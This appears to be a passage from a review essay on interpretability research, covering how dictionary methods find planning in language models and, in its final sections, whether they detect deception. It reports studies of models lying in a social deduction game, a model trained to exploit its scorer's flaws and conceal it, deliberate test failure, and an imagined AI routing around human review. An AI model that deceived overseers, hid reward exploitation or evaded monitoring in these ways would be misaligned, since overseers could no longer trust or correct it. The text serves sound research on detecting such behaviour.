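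*Circuit Tracing* reports such tests on the 18-layer model. The graph's estimate of how strongly one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first latent off. The researchers also made the same disturbance in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries were better at reconstruction but did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and much worse on their size, which suggests that scale alone may not fix these discrepancies. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation causes some of the error in size.

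Cross-layer transcoders are unfaithful partly by design, because they can collapse a computation that the model spreads over several layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. This version is much easier to read, but it omits how Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer in the ordinary transcoders.

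Still, the graphs identify some real mechanisms. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph includes a step for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with California ones in the original model, which then answered Sacramento. A graph is best treated as a source of hypotheses, which can be good but need support from interventions on the original model.

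### Is the structure in the model or in the text?

Sensible latents may also fail to reflect what a model computes. Language has plenty of structure of its own, so an SAE might produce such latents by describing the text that passes through the model, regardless of what the model does with it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. They tested automatically written labels for a sample of the latents. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for latents from the random models scored about as well as labels for latents from trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

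But in random networks, the latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The experiment shows that a high interpretability score can't rule out that an SAE on a trained model has found only the structure of the text, but it doesn't show that this is the case. It also shows that latents for single words are particularly weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

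Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. Across their tests, SAEs with random components scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents. They did slightly better at targeted edits to the model, at 0.73 against 0.72. These results are slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6 that training can choose freely. But good scores on standard tests evidently don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

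The differences between SAEs trained on the same data, which also appeared in the work on curves, can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random initialization. The SAEs shared about 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. If one dictionary has no latent for a concept, a dictionary from another run might.

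Disagreement between runs can be worst for the latents that look most important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's performance. In five models with a strongly dominant direction, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of latents whose unwanted side effects cancel out, so removing one latent breaks the cancellation and greatly harms performance. Adding a penalty on the total strength of the latents raised agreement among the top 50 from 6% to 95% in GPT-2, with almost no change in reconstruction. This particular failure is therefore easy to fix, but without the fix, a researcher who looked only at the top-ranked latents would mostly see ones that another training run would not reproduce.

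Parameter decomposition avoids some of these doubts by taking apart the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of simpler components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and looks for components of which only a few matter on any given input. If P₂ does not matter on some input, removing it should leave the output unchanged. Activations depend on both the text and the model, whereas the weights are the same for every text, so the components are parts of the mechanism itself. The weights of attention layers can be included too. But the method still assumes that a few components do the work at any one time, and a computation that draws on most of the network at once could be as hard to describe in weights as it is in activations.

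## Experiments on planning

A large reconstruction error does not show whether a dictionary has missed planning or anything else of interest, so several groups have looked for planning directly. They mostly use short tasks in which a good sentence depends on a later word, such as a rhyme, because the experimenter then knows what the model would need to plan.

### What counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, sets two conditions. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation that

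1. causes it to write that word at some point beyond the next token (*forward planning*), and
2. causes it to write a context that suits the word (*backward planning*).

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That meets the first condition, but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation hasn't affected the word in between. By contrast, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

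Many earlier studies trained a probe to predict a later word from earlier activations and treated the probe's success as evidence of planning. A successful probe meets neither condition. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also gave real models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original. They still had access to the story's first sentence through the other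 tokens, so they presumably chose the animal when they reached that word. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either, since "a small, curious" could describe a mouse as well as a fox.

A dictionary latent for a word may also fire before the word appears without being part of a plan to write it. To test whether it is, researchers have to change the latent's activation and see how the model's output changes.

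### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a two-line poem. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines, where cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Latents for the sound of "it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and finding a rhyme at the end.

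Interventions supported both conditions. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and added a "green" latent from another poem. This made "green" a likely last word, but only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed to fit. With "green" injected, a poem about moonlight continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original poem, the "rabbit" latents fed into latents for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that led up to "habit" instead.

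A sparse dictionary can capture at least a small plan, but it is less clear how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, either the transcoder lacked latents for the planned words or the model did not plan, and the dictionary alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which describe a noun that takes "an". All five models wrote "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". The models usually named the intended noun once they had the right article, so not knowing the noun doesn't explain the errors.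 In a similar counting task, small models did the subtraction correctly but then wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers built attribution graphs from transcoders. On the prompt about financial records, latents for "accountant" in the largest model were active at "is" and fed latents that promoted "an". To find latents for a planned noun automatically, the researchers looked for those active on the last token that either promoted the noun directly or had it in at least five of their ten most strongly activating passages.

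Setting these latents to zero made models less likely to write "an" in examples they had gotten right. Raising them to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely in examples the models had gotten wrong, while boosting random latents did not help. The boost also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Examples that called for "a" hardly changed. Since "a" is the usual article, a model can get those right without planning.

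Planning latents such as "accountant" have most of their effect through other latents, including the ones for saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this against a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" latent happens to point partly along the direction that makes "an" more likely, with no intermediate step. When they changed the planning latents while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker, and boosting the planning latents now did harm as often as good.

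Two related tasks show how hard it is to interpret a missing latent. In Spanish, where the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the noun, Hanna and Ameisen found few planning latents, and changing them had little effect. In the counting task, latents for the planned number were common when the answer was 1 and less common for larger numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models treat small numbers specially or the transcoders missed latents for the larger ones.

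### Disagreement over couplets

To test for planning more than one word past the next token, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and its attribution graphs suggest that it mostly works out the rhyme near the end of the second line. There, latents that detect the approaching line end lead the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward.

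Researchers tested for planning by suppressing the rhyme latents at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different rhyme. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones had. A small minority of couplets had latents for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night", so there may be some planning over a phrase, but there was little sign of planning over a whole line.

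Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a different conclusion without using a dictionary. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen-3 family. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

and added it to a single token at the end of the first line. This worked in all 23 models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the normal rhyme did without steering. In one couplet about a house of reddish brick, the second line changed from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

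To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining text. If a model reads only "And stood for years, enduring every" and still tends to end with an "-ick" word, the line itself must lead towards that rhyme. Every model completed the line with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

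Part of the conflict probably comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while checking whether the new line helped, which could hide a small benefit. Their rule for finding rhyme latents also missed many of them, so the steering may have changed only part of the plan. On the other hand, a line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if the model starts preparing for the rhyme only two or three words before the end. Both teams report that planning gets stronger with scale.

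A more basic objection to steering at the last word of the first line is that the model has to rhyme with that word, so changing its representation may change what the model has to rhyme with rather than its plan for the rhyme. The newline is a better place to look for a plan, because the model doesn't need to store anything about the rhyme there unless it is planning ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the newline with the last word of the first line in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme much better from the newline than from the tokens that followed. They then took a prompt whose first line ended in, say, "fright" and replaced activations with those from a matching prompt where it ended in "fear". Replacing the newline's activations in every layer produced the other rhyme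 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. Replacing the last word's activations produced it 75% to 85% of the time in the largest model of each family. So most of these models get the rhyme by attending back to the word they have to rhyme with, and make almost no use of the information about the rhyme at the newline.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used SAEs on MLP outputs to study Gemma-2-2B. They gave the instruction-tuned version the carrot line, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Latents that promote "habit" affected the text only at the last step, which suggests that the model improvised.

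| Study | Models | Main tool | Can a change before the second line alter its rhyme? | Do the words before the rhyme adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | Yes, at the newline | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Transcoders | Yes, in the larger models | Very little |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Average differences | Yes, mainly at the last word | Yes |
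| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Swapped activations | At the newline, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | SAEs | No, on the carrot couplet | No |

When a dictionary shows no plan at the newline in a small open model, the model may well have none there. Haiku and Gemma-3-27B appear to be unusual in storing one there.

### Does seeing a plan require a transcoder?

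The first version of Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) concluded that CLT dictionaries were necessary for seeing a model's plan. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for committing to an answer early and never correcting it. In Gemma 2 2B, six methods that Jacopin described as working on the residual stream never made the target rhyme the model's top prediction. The same kind of steering vector could change a factual answer from Paris to Berlin, so the vectors seemed to work. When Jacopin suppressed the CLT latents for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around", the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.46.

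The comparison was uneven. According to Jacopin's appendix, four of the six failed methods injected CLT latents, as the successful method did, but chose them differently. None of the six suppressed the natural rhyme first, and they counted as successes only if the target became the top prediction, while the successful method only had to raise the target's probability. Even with the successful method, the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only 9 of 136 tests with the smaller Gemma dictionary.

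In July 2026, Jacopin published a corrected version that limits the claim about CLTs to the six methods tested, citing a contrary result from Maar and colleagues, whose simple steering vectors do change rhymes. It also corrects the location of the intervention, which works at the last token of the prompt. Later experiments found that the newline has no causal role in these models. Because the intervention acts just before the model writes the word being measured, it provides little evidence about planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. A proposed minimum depth for planning, somewhere above 16 layers, is now only a hypothesis based on two models.

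What remains is a successful use of CLT latents to change a rhyme, without good evidence that other methods can't do the same.

### Attention heads that carry a plan

Jacopin also measured which attention heads responded to the intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 21 changed the most, and its attention to the token where Jacopin intervened fell from 0.32 to 0.27. This measurement comes from a single prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, a different head responded most on each prompt.

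Other teams have stronger causal evidence. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma2 9B that attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. On four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The heads attend to the same places throughout the second line but influence the text only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. A different head mattered most when the same model planned the answer to a question, so the model does not seem to have one general planning mechanism.

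Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma-3-27B carry rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only the information that these heads carry between the two tokens produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline had no effect.

That last result matters for transcoders because they describe only what MLPs do, and in Gemma-3-27B the step that puts the plan in place happens in attention. An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why those heads attend where they do. Jacopin presents the attention heads as filling a gap that Lindsey and colleagues had acknowledged in their method, although their remark was about a circuit for antonyms, not the poem.

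Even when latents don't show their role on their own, researchers can sometimes test it by suppressing them. Hanna and Ameisen suspected that latents marking the end of the first line directed attention to the rhyme. When they strongly suppressed these latents, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly, and their text stayed fluent.

### A plan's content and the procedure that chose it

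The latents in these studies represent the planned word. The "green" latent that Lindsey and colleagues used fires on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" latent seems to represent accountants in general rather than anything specific to planning. It counts as part of a plan because of when it fires and what it causes.

An auditor who searched a dictionary's labels for "planning" would therefore probably find none of these latents, even though the dictionary has captured the plan. The researchers could recognise it because they knew, or could easily find out, which word the model was going to write. To someone without that knowledge, a "rabbit" latent on a newline is just one of many active latents. Nainani and colleagues suggest listing the active latents that promote words not yet in the text as a possible way round this. This could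 work for a rhyme, but it would be less useful for a plan to mislead someone, which need not involve any particular word.

Recognising a plan reveals only what the model has chosen. Someone worried about an AI system would also want to know which alternatives it considered, what it compared them on, and what would have changed its choice. Attribution graphs provide some of this information. In the carrot poem, the graph shows the sound "it" producing two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and the chosen word then shaping the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues do not describe any step that weighs one candidate against the other. There may be no such step, and the stronger latent may simply determine the word.

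A procedure is harder for a dictionary to capture because it consists of the steps that turn one set of activations into the next, and no single activation contains it. These steps depend on the model's weights and attention patterns. Transcoders are better suited than SAEs to capturing procedures because the connections between their latents describe some of these steps.

### Planning that a dictionary search cannot find

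Using dictionaries to find out how much models plan is circular, as Nainani and colleagues' definition shows. They count a model as planning only if some latent points towards a future word and suppressing that latent changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the future word. A model with a plan that no latent captured would therefore not count as planning.

They applied it to 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, latents for "1" were already active when the model was about to write a comma inside a sorting function. The solution needed a "1" later, to sort by the second item in each pair. Suppressing those latents made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The base version of the model, before instruction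 tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones, which is some evidence that the two labels reflect a real difference. But the other 36 problems got neither label, so 13 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often the model plans.

Jacopin ran into the same limit when looking for planning outside poetry. A search through about 2.5 million CLT latents found none specific to programming types or to cooking. The latents for "for" concerned the English preposition, and those for "ground" had nothing to do with beef. Jacopin draws the sensible conclusion that the model may plan in these areas in ways the dictionary doesn't show. (The search itself was also narrow, because it matched latents to the words they directly promote and would miss a latent that worked through later layers.)

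To show that a dictionary has missed a plan, researchers need a second method that finds the plan in the same model. None of these studies quite does this. The nearest case is the Qwen-3 family, where Maar and colleagues found backward planning in couplets by steering and Hanna and Ameisen found very little with transcoders, but the two teams measured different things. Gemma-3-27B would be a better test, because swapping activations shows that it uses rhyme information at the newline, and Google DeepMind has released dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Researchers could check whether any latents at the newline represent the rhyme and, if so, whether changing them redirects the line as reliably as replacing the whole activation. If an SAE on the residual stream passed this test and a transcoder failed, the plan would be out of scope for the transcoder but not for dictionary learning in general.

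### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Choosing a rhyme requires little search because the model needs only one suitable word. Games require a player to think through several moves, and researchers have found mechanisms for this in game-playing networks, mostly without using dictionary learning.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, on a set of puzzles. They hypothesized that its network would store information about a future move on the squares that the move involves. They swapped activations and found that the destination square of the move two turns ahead was unusually important to the network's current choice. They also found attention heads that seem to help the network consider the consequences of future moves, including one that carries information from later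 moves back to earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so finding a look-ahead mechanism doesn't guarantee that the mechanism decides the move.

The most complete account of a planning procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes a plan, a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best. The network studied has only 1.29 million parameters. A linear probe on its activations could predict its box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy,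 and changing the activations the probe read often changed the next push. The plan became longer and more accurate when the network had extra time before moving. The researchers found no representation of how good each plan was, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square on the board. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Fifty-nine channels hold paths like this. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

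The weights between these channels contain much of the procedure. Some of them extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps so another route can emerge. When two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested their understanding by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 one.

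Researchers have tried SAEs on both games. In the 2024 Sokoban study, SAE latents for the network's actions scored 5.9% lower on F1, on average, than the network's individual channels. This doesn't show that the SAEs missed the plan. The channels were already easy to read, so there was probably little superposition to undo. Even a perfect SAE would have recovered only the paths, because the rules for extending and erasing them are in the weights. A sparse dictionary that predicted each step's activations from the previous step's might recover something like the rules.

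*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies SAEs to Leela, using a dictionary designed to favour latents that distinguish one representation from another, and looks for planning concepts among those latents. The researcher therefore supplies a contrast that an ordinary SAE would have to discover. Any concepts found this way would still be content in the activations, whereas much of the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues describe takes place in attention heads that move information between squares. A more direct test would be to train an ordinary SAE on the activations where Jenner and colleagues' probe succeeded and check whether any latent identifies the move two turns ahead.

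### Plans that last thousands of tokens

The plans in the language model studies are very short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. An AI agent working on a long task may write many thousands of tokens between forming an intention and acting on it. These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a dictionary would show such a plan.

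Agents write down much of their planning, so a person or another model can read it. A goal that the agent doesn't write down is harder to detect. It probably can't be stored as a specific word, as the rhymes are. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the exact token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. A long-lasting goal would have to be more abstract, and the model might work it out again from the text at each step. SAE training ignores token order, so it could also split such a goal across many latents.

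Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are also harder to test in agents. To check that an early representation causes a later action, a researcher would have to change the representation and rerun the agent, perhaps many times, because two runs can diverge for unrelated reasons. To check that the steps in between serve the goal, the researcher needs steps that would make less sense without it. Writing "an" is such a step when the goal is to write "accountant", but opening a file is compatible with almost any goal.

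Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing its causes. This requires first finding a direction that represents the action, for example with a probe, and they note that little past work has traced causes this way. They also give a reason to expect agents to plan more than the models they studied. During pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts the next word. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so planning ahead helps it more.

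## Experiments on deception

The rhyme experiments worked because researchers knew which word to look for, but no particular word marks a statement as a lie. "The files are all deleted" is honest if the files are gone and deceptive if the model represents them as still there, so the difference depends on how the sentence relates to other things in the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Strategic deception therefore involves what the model takes to be true, what it says, and what it is trying to achieve.

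### Must a model represent that it is deceiving?

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that calling a model deceptive describes its beliefs and desires, whereas a latent is part of a description of how the model computes. Sometimes the two descriptions match, as when a single direction in a model reliably makes it refuse requests. But deception might instead consist of several simpler states, have several overlapping mechanisms, or arise from the computation as a whole. A dictionary could then capture the individual parts and still have no latent for deception. Angelou and Smith borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and museums and then asks where the university is.

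A chess program, for example, may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but Smith and colleagues note that the program needs no variable for them, because its search can find each one independently.

The essay *Deep Deceptiveness* makes a similar point about an imagined AI trained to avoid thinking about deceiving its operators. The AI notices that long instructions to a laboratory cause delays. The delays come from human review, but the AI treats them as an obstacle, translates the problem into an abstract graph, and finds a schedule that avoids them. This evades its overseers, although no single step was about deception. The essay acknowledges that the story's details are implausible, but the story shows how a dictionary could describe every step correctly without giving a reader any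 reason to worry.

A list of active latents can also fail to show how concepts are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether representations have any organisation beyond a "bag of features". Suppose a model represents a door as locked but says it is open, and the active latents are "locked", "open", "fact" and "claim". The same four would be active if the model represented the door as open but said it was locked. The list distinguishes the two cases only if the model uses different directions for "locked" as a fact and "locked" as a claim.

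Even perfect latents for the components of deception may not be enough to capture it. Suppose a dictionary has a latent T that fires when the model represents a statement as true, and a latent S that fires when the model asserts that statement.

| T: represents the statement as true | S: asserts the statement | Do the two conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 (denies it) | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
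| 0 | 0 (denies it) | No |

Each latent fires in one honest case and one dishonest case, so neither is informative alone. No weighted sum of the two separates the honest cases from the dishonest ones either. Suppose an alarm sounds when aT + bS exceeds a threshold c. The second row requires a > c and the third requires b > c, so a + b > 2c. The last row requires c to be at least zero. Therefore a + b > c, and the alarm also sounds in the first row, where the model is honestly stating a truth.

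A linear probe draws the same kind of flat boundary, and so does a single latent in a ReLU SAE. Two latents could do the job between them, one for denying what the model represents as true and one for asserting what it represents as false, but the concept would then be fragmented. One direction can mark the conflict only if the model has compared the two itself and written down the result. (Even then, the conflict isn't the same as deception, since an actor's lines can conflict with what the actor believes.)

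One reply, as before, is that a model must compute the comparison and store it in the residual stream if it uses the comparison later. If a model tells a customer that a refund went through and then steers the conversation away from the failed payment, information about the failure has to reach the later tokens. Strategic deception seems to favour this reply. Smith and colleagues contrast it with a stick insect's camouflage, which is passive, and an opossum playing dead, which is a reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would act differently against a different opponent. A model can adapt to its listener in this way only if it somehow represents the listener's beliefs.

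The reply is convincing about the components of deception but less convincing about how they relate. The false claim stays in the text and the model can look up the truth again, so it can compare the two whenever it needs to instead of storing the result. Or it may never compare them, because choosing whatever sentence will satisfy the customer requires a model to represent what satisfies customers, but not that the sentence is false.

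A commenter on Angelou and Smith's post proposed a more modest target. If a model's belief in a fact has a simple representation, researchers could catch every case in which the model represents one thing and says another, including strategic deception. Smith doubted both steps. A model may well store "Paris is in France" in a simple way but work out "this safeguard is adequate" on the spot. It may also say what its listener wants to hear without representing whether it is true. A model can also mislead by leaving things out, without making a false statement that researchers could catch.

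### The Secret Agenda game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested latents whose labels mention deception. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret factions and the minority can win by getting its leader elected. They gave each model an invented transcript of the earlier rounds, in which it was the hidden Fascist Leader. In round six, the other players demand to know which side it is on. Lying is illegal in the game, but nobody enforces the law. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

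All 38 models lied at least once, and all six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once in that version. Some models lied much less than others. Grok 3, for example, lied in two games out of ten. Each model played only 2 to 30 times, so these rates are uncertain.

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope SAEs. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Of the latents they expected to see, only the one for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

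Steering was no more successful. The team chose more than 100 latents with relevant labels from a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B by the interpretability company Goodfire, and turned them down or up as far as possible. The model, as leader of the Slugs, still claimed to be a Snail, although the same controls could stop it from mentioning bananas.

An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lying, but the text became barely coherent. Turning up a latent labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up another, labeled "people falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't, so this latent apparently has some causal connection with lying, though it is more useful for causing lies than for preventing them.

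DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the labels are inaccurate or the SAEs don't capture the mechanism behind strategic lying. Their evidence fits the first explanation better, which would make this a case of unrecognised latents rather than omitted ones. The passages behind the label "deception and betrayal" are presumably about deception, in novels or news reports. A sentence such as "I am a Liberal" is not, so we would expect a latent for the topic to stay inactive on it whether or not another latent, with an unhelpful label, tracked the lie. Absorption could also explain the inactivity. Suppressing the labelled latents didn't stop the lies, but this is weak evidence that the SAEs omit the mechanism, because turning off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing.

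To show omission, DeLeeuw and colleagues would have needed to search all the latents for any that separated lies from honest answers. The game is well suited to this because a model that really is a Liberal would also say "I am a Liberal", so a lie and an honest answer could use the same words. They don't report this comparison.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched without labels, using 149 prompts about insider trading. They sorted a Llama model's responses by whether it made the illegal trade, found the trade but did not make it, or refused. They then averaged each latent's activation separately over the trades and the refusals. In plots, the dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models both separated the two groups clearly. They take this as a sign that unlabelled latents carry information that the labels miss.

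But this experiment compares trading with refusing to trade, neither of which is a lie. In the smaller model's dictionary, the latents that differed most between the two groups have labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". An answer that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, so these latents could separate the groups without representing anything about ethics or honesty.

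The researchers acknowledge a more basic weakness in the game. Its prompt begins by ordering the model to play ruthlessly to win. A model that obeys may be playing a villain at the user's request, in which case it is not obviously deceiving anyone. If it isn't, the deception latents correctly stayed inactive.

### Latents that separate concealment from confession

James Hoffend, an independent researcher, made a better-matched comparison using a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The training data includes 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the behaviour and the other confesses to it. Hoffend ran both kinds of response through the model and found 43 latents, out of about 65,000, that were reliably more active on concealment, even after a strict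 correction for the number of tests.

So latents can separate concealing text from confessing text, but it is less clear that they represent concealment. One of the latents that Hoffend examined responds to praise for the question, as in "That's an excellent question", and another to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Evasive answers contain many such phrases, but so do plenty of innocent ones. The model also read each response without the prompt, which strengthens this doubt because "I'm designed to be helpful" is evasive only as an answer to certain questions. When Hoffend included the whole conversation, the difference disappeared.

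In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend then followed four of the latents through three stages of training. The model first read documents about the flaws, then learned to exploit them, and finally learned to resist interrogation about them. The figures below are the average activation on concealing responses minus the average on confessing ones.

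| Latent | After reading about the flaws | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the question | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Latent 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Latent 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The responses were the same at every stage, so wording alone can't explain why the first two latents began to separate them only at the last stage. The training must have changed how the model processes those words. However, the Llama model already showed about half of the final difference for the praise latent before any of this training. A monitor based on latent 33404 (third row) at the first stage would have lost about nine tenths of its signal by the second.

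Hoffend acknowledges three technical limits. SAEs are trained on single tokens, but the analysis averaged the activations over each response before passing them to the SAE, which could have hidden brief signals. It also used a statistical test for independent groups on paired data. Nobody has steered with these latents to test whether they cause concealment.

### Linear probes for deception

A linear probe does not use a dictionary. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model simple factual statements, preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The wording of the response was the same in both cases. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions using only tokens from before the end of the statement, where the model had not yet made a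 true or false claim.

They then tested the probe on very different material, including a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information and a model that deliberately failed a test of its abilities. The probe's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999; random guessing would give 0.5. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

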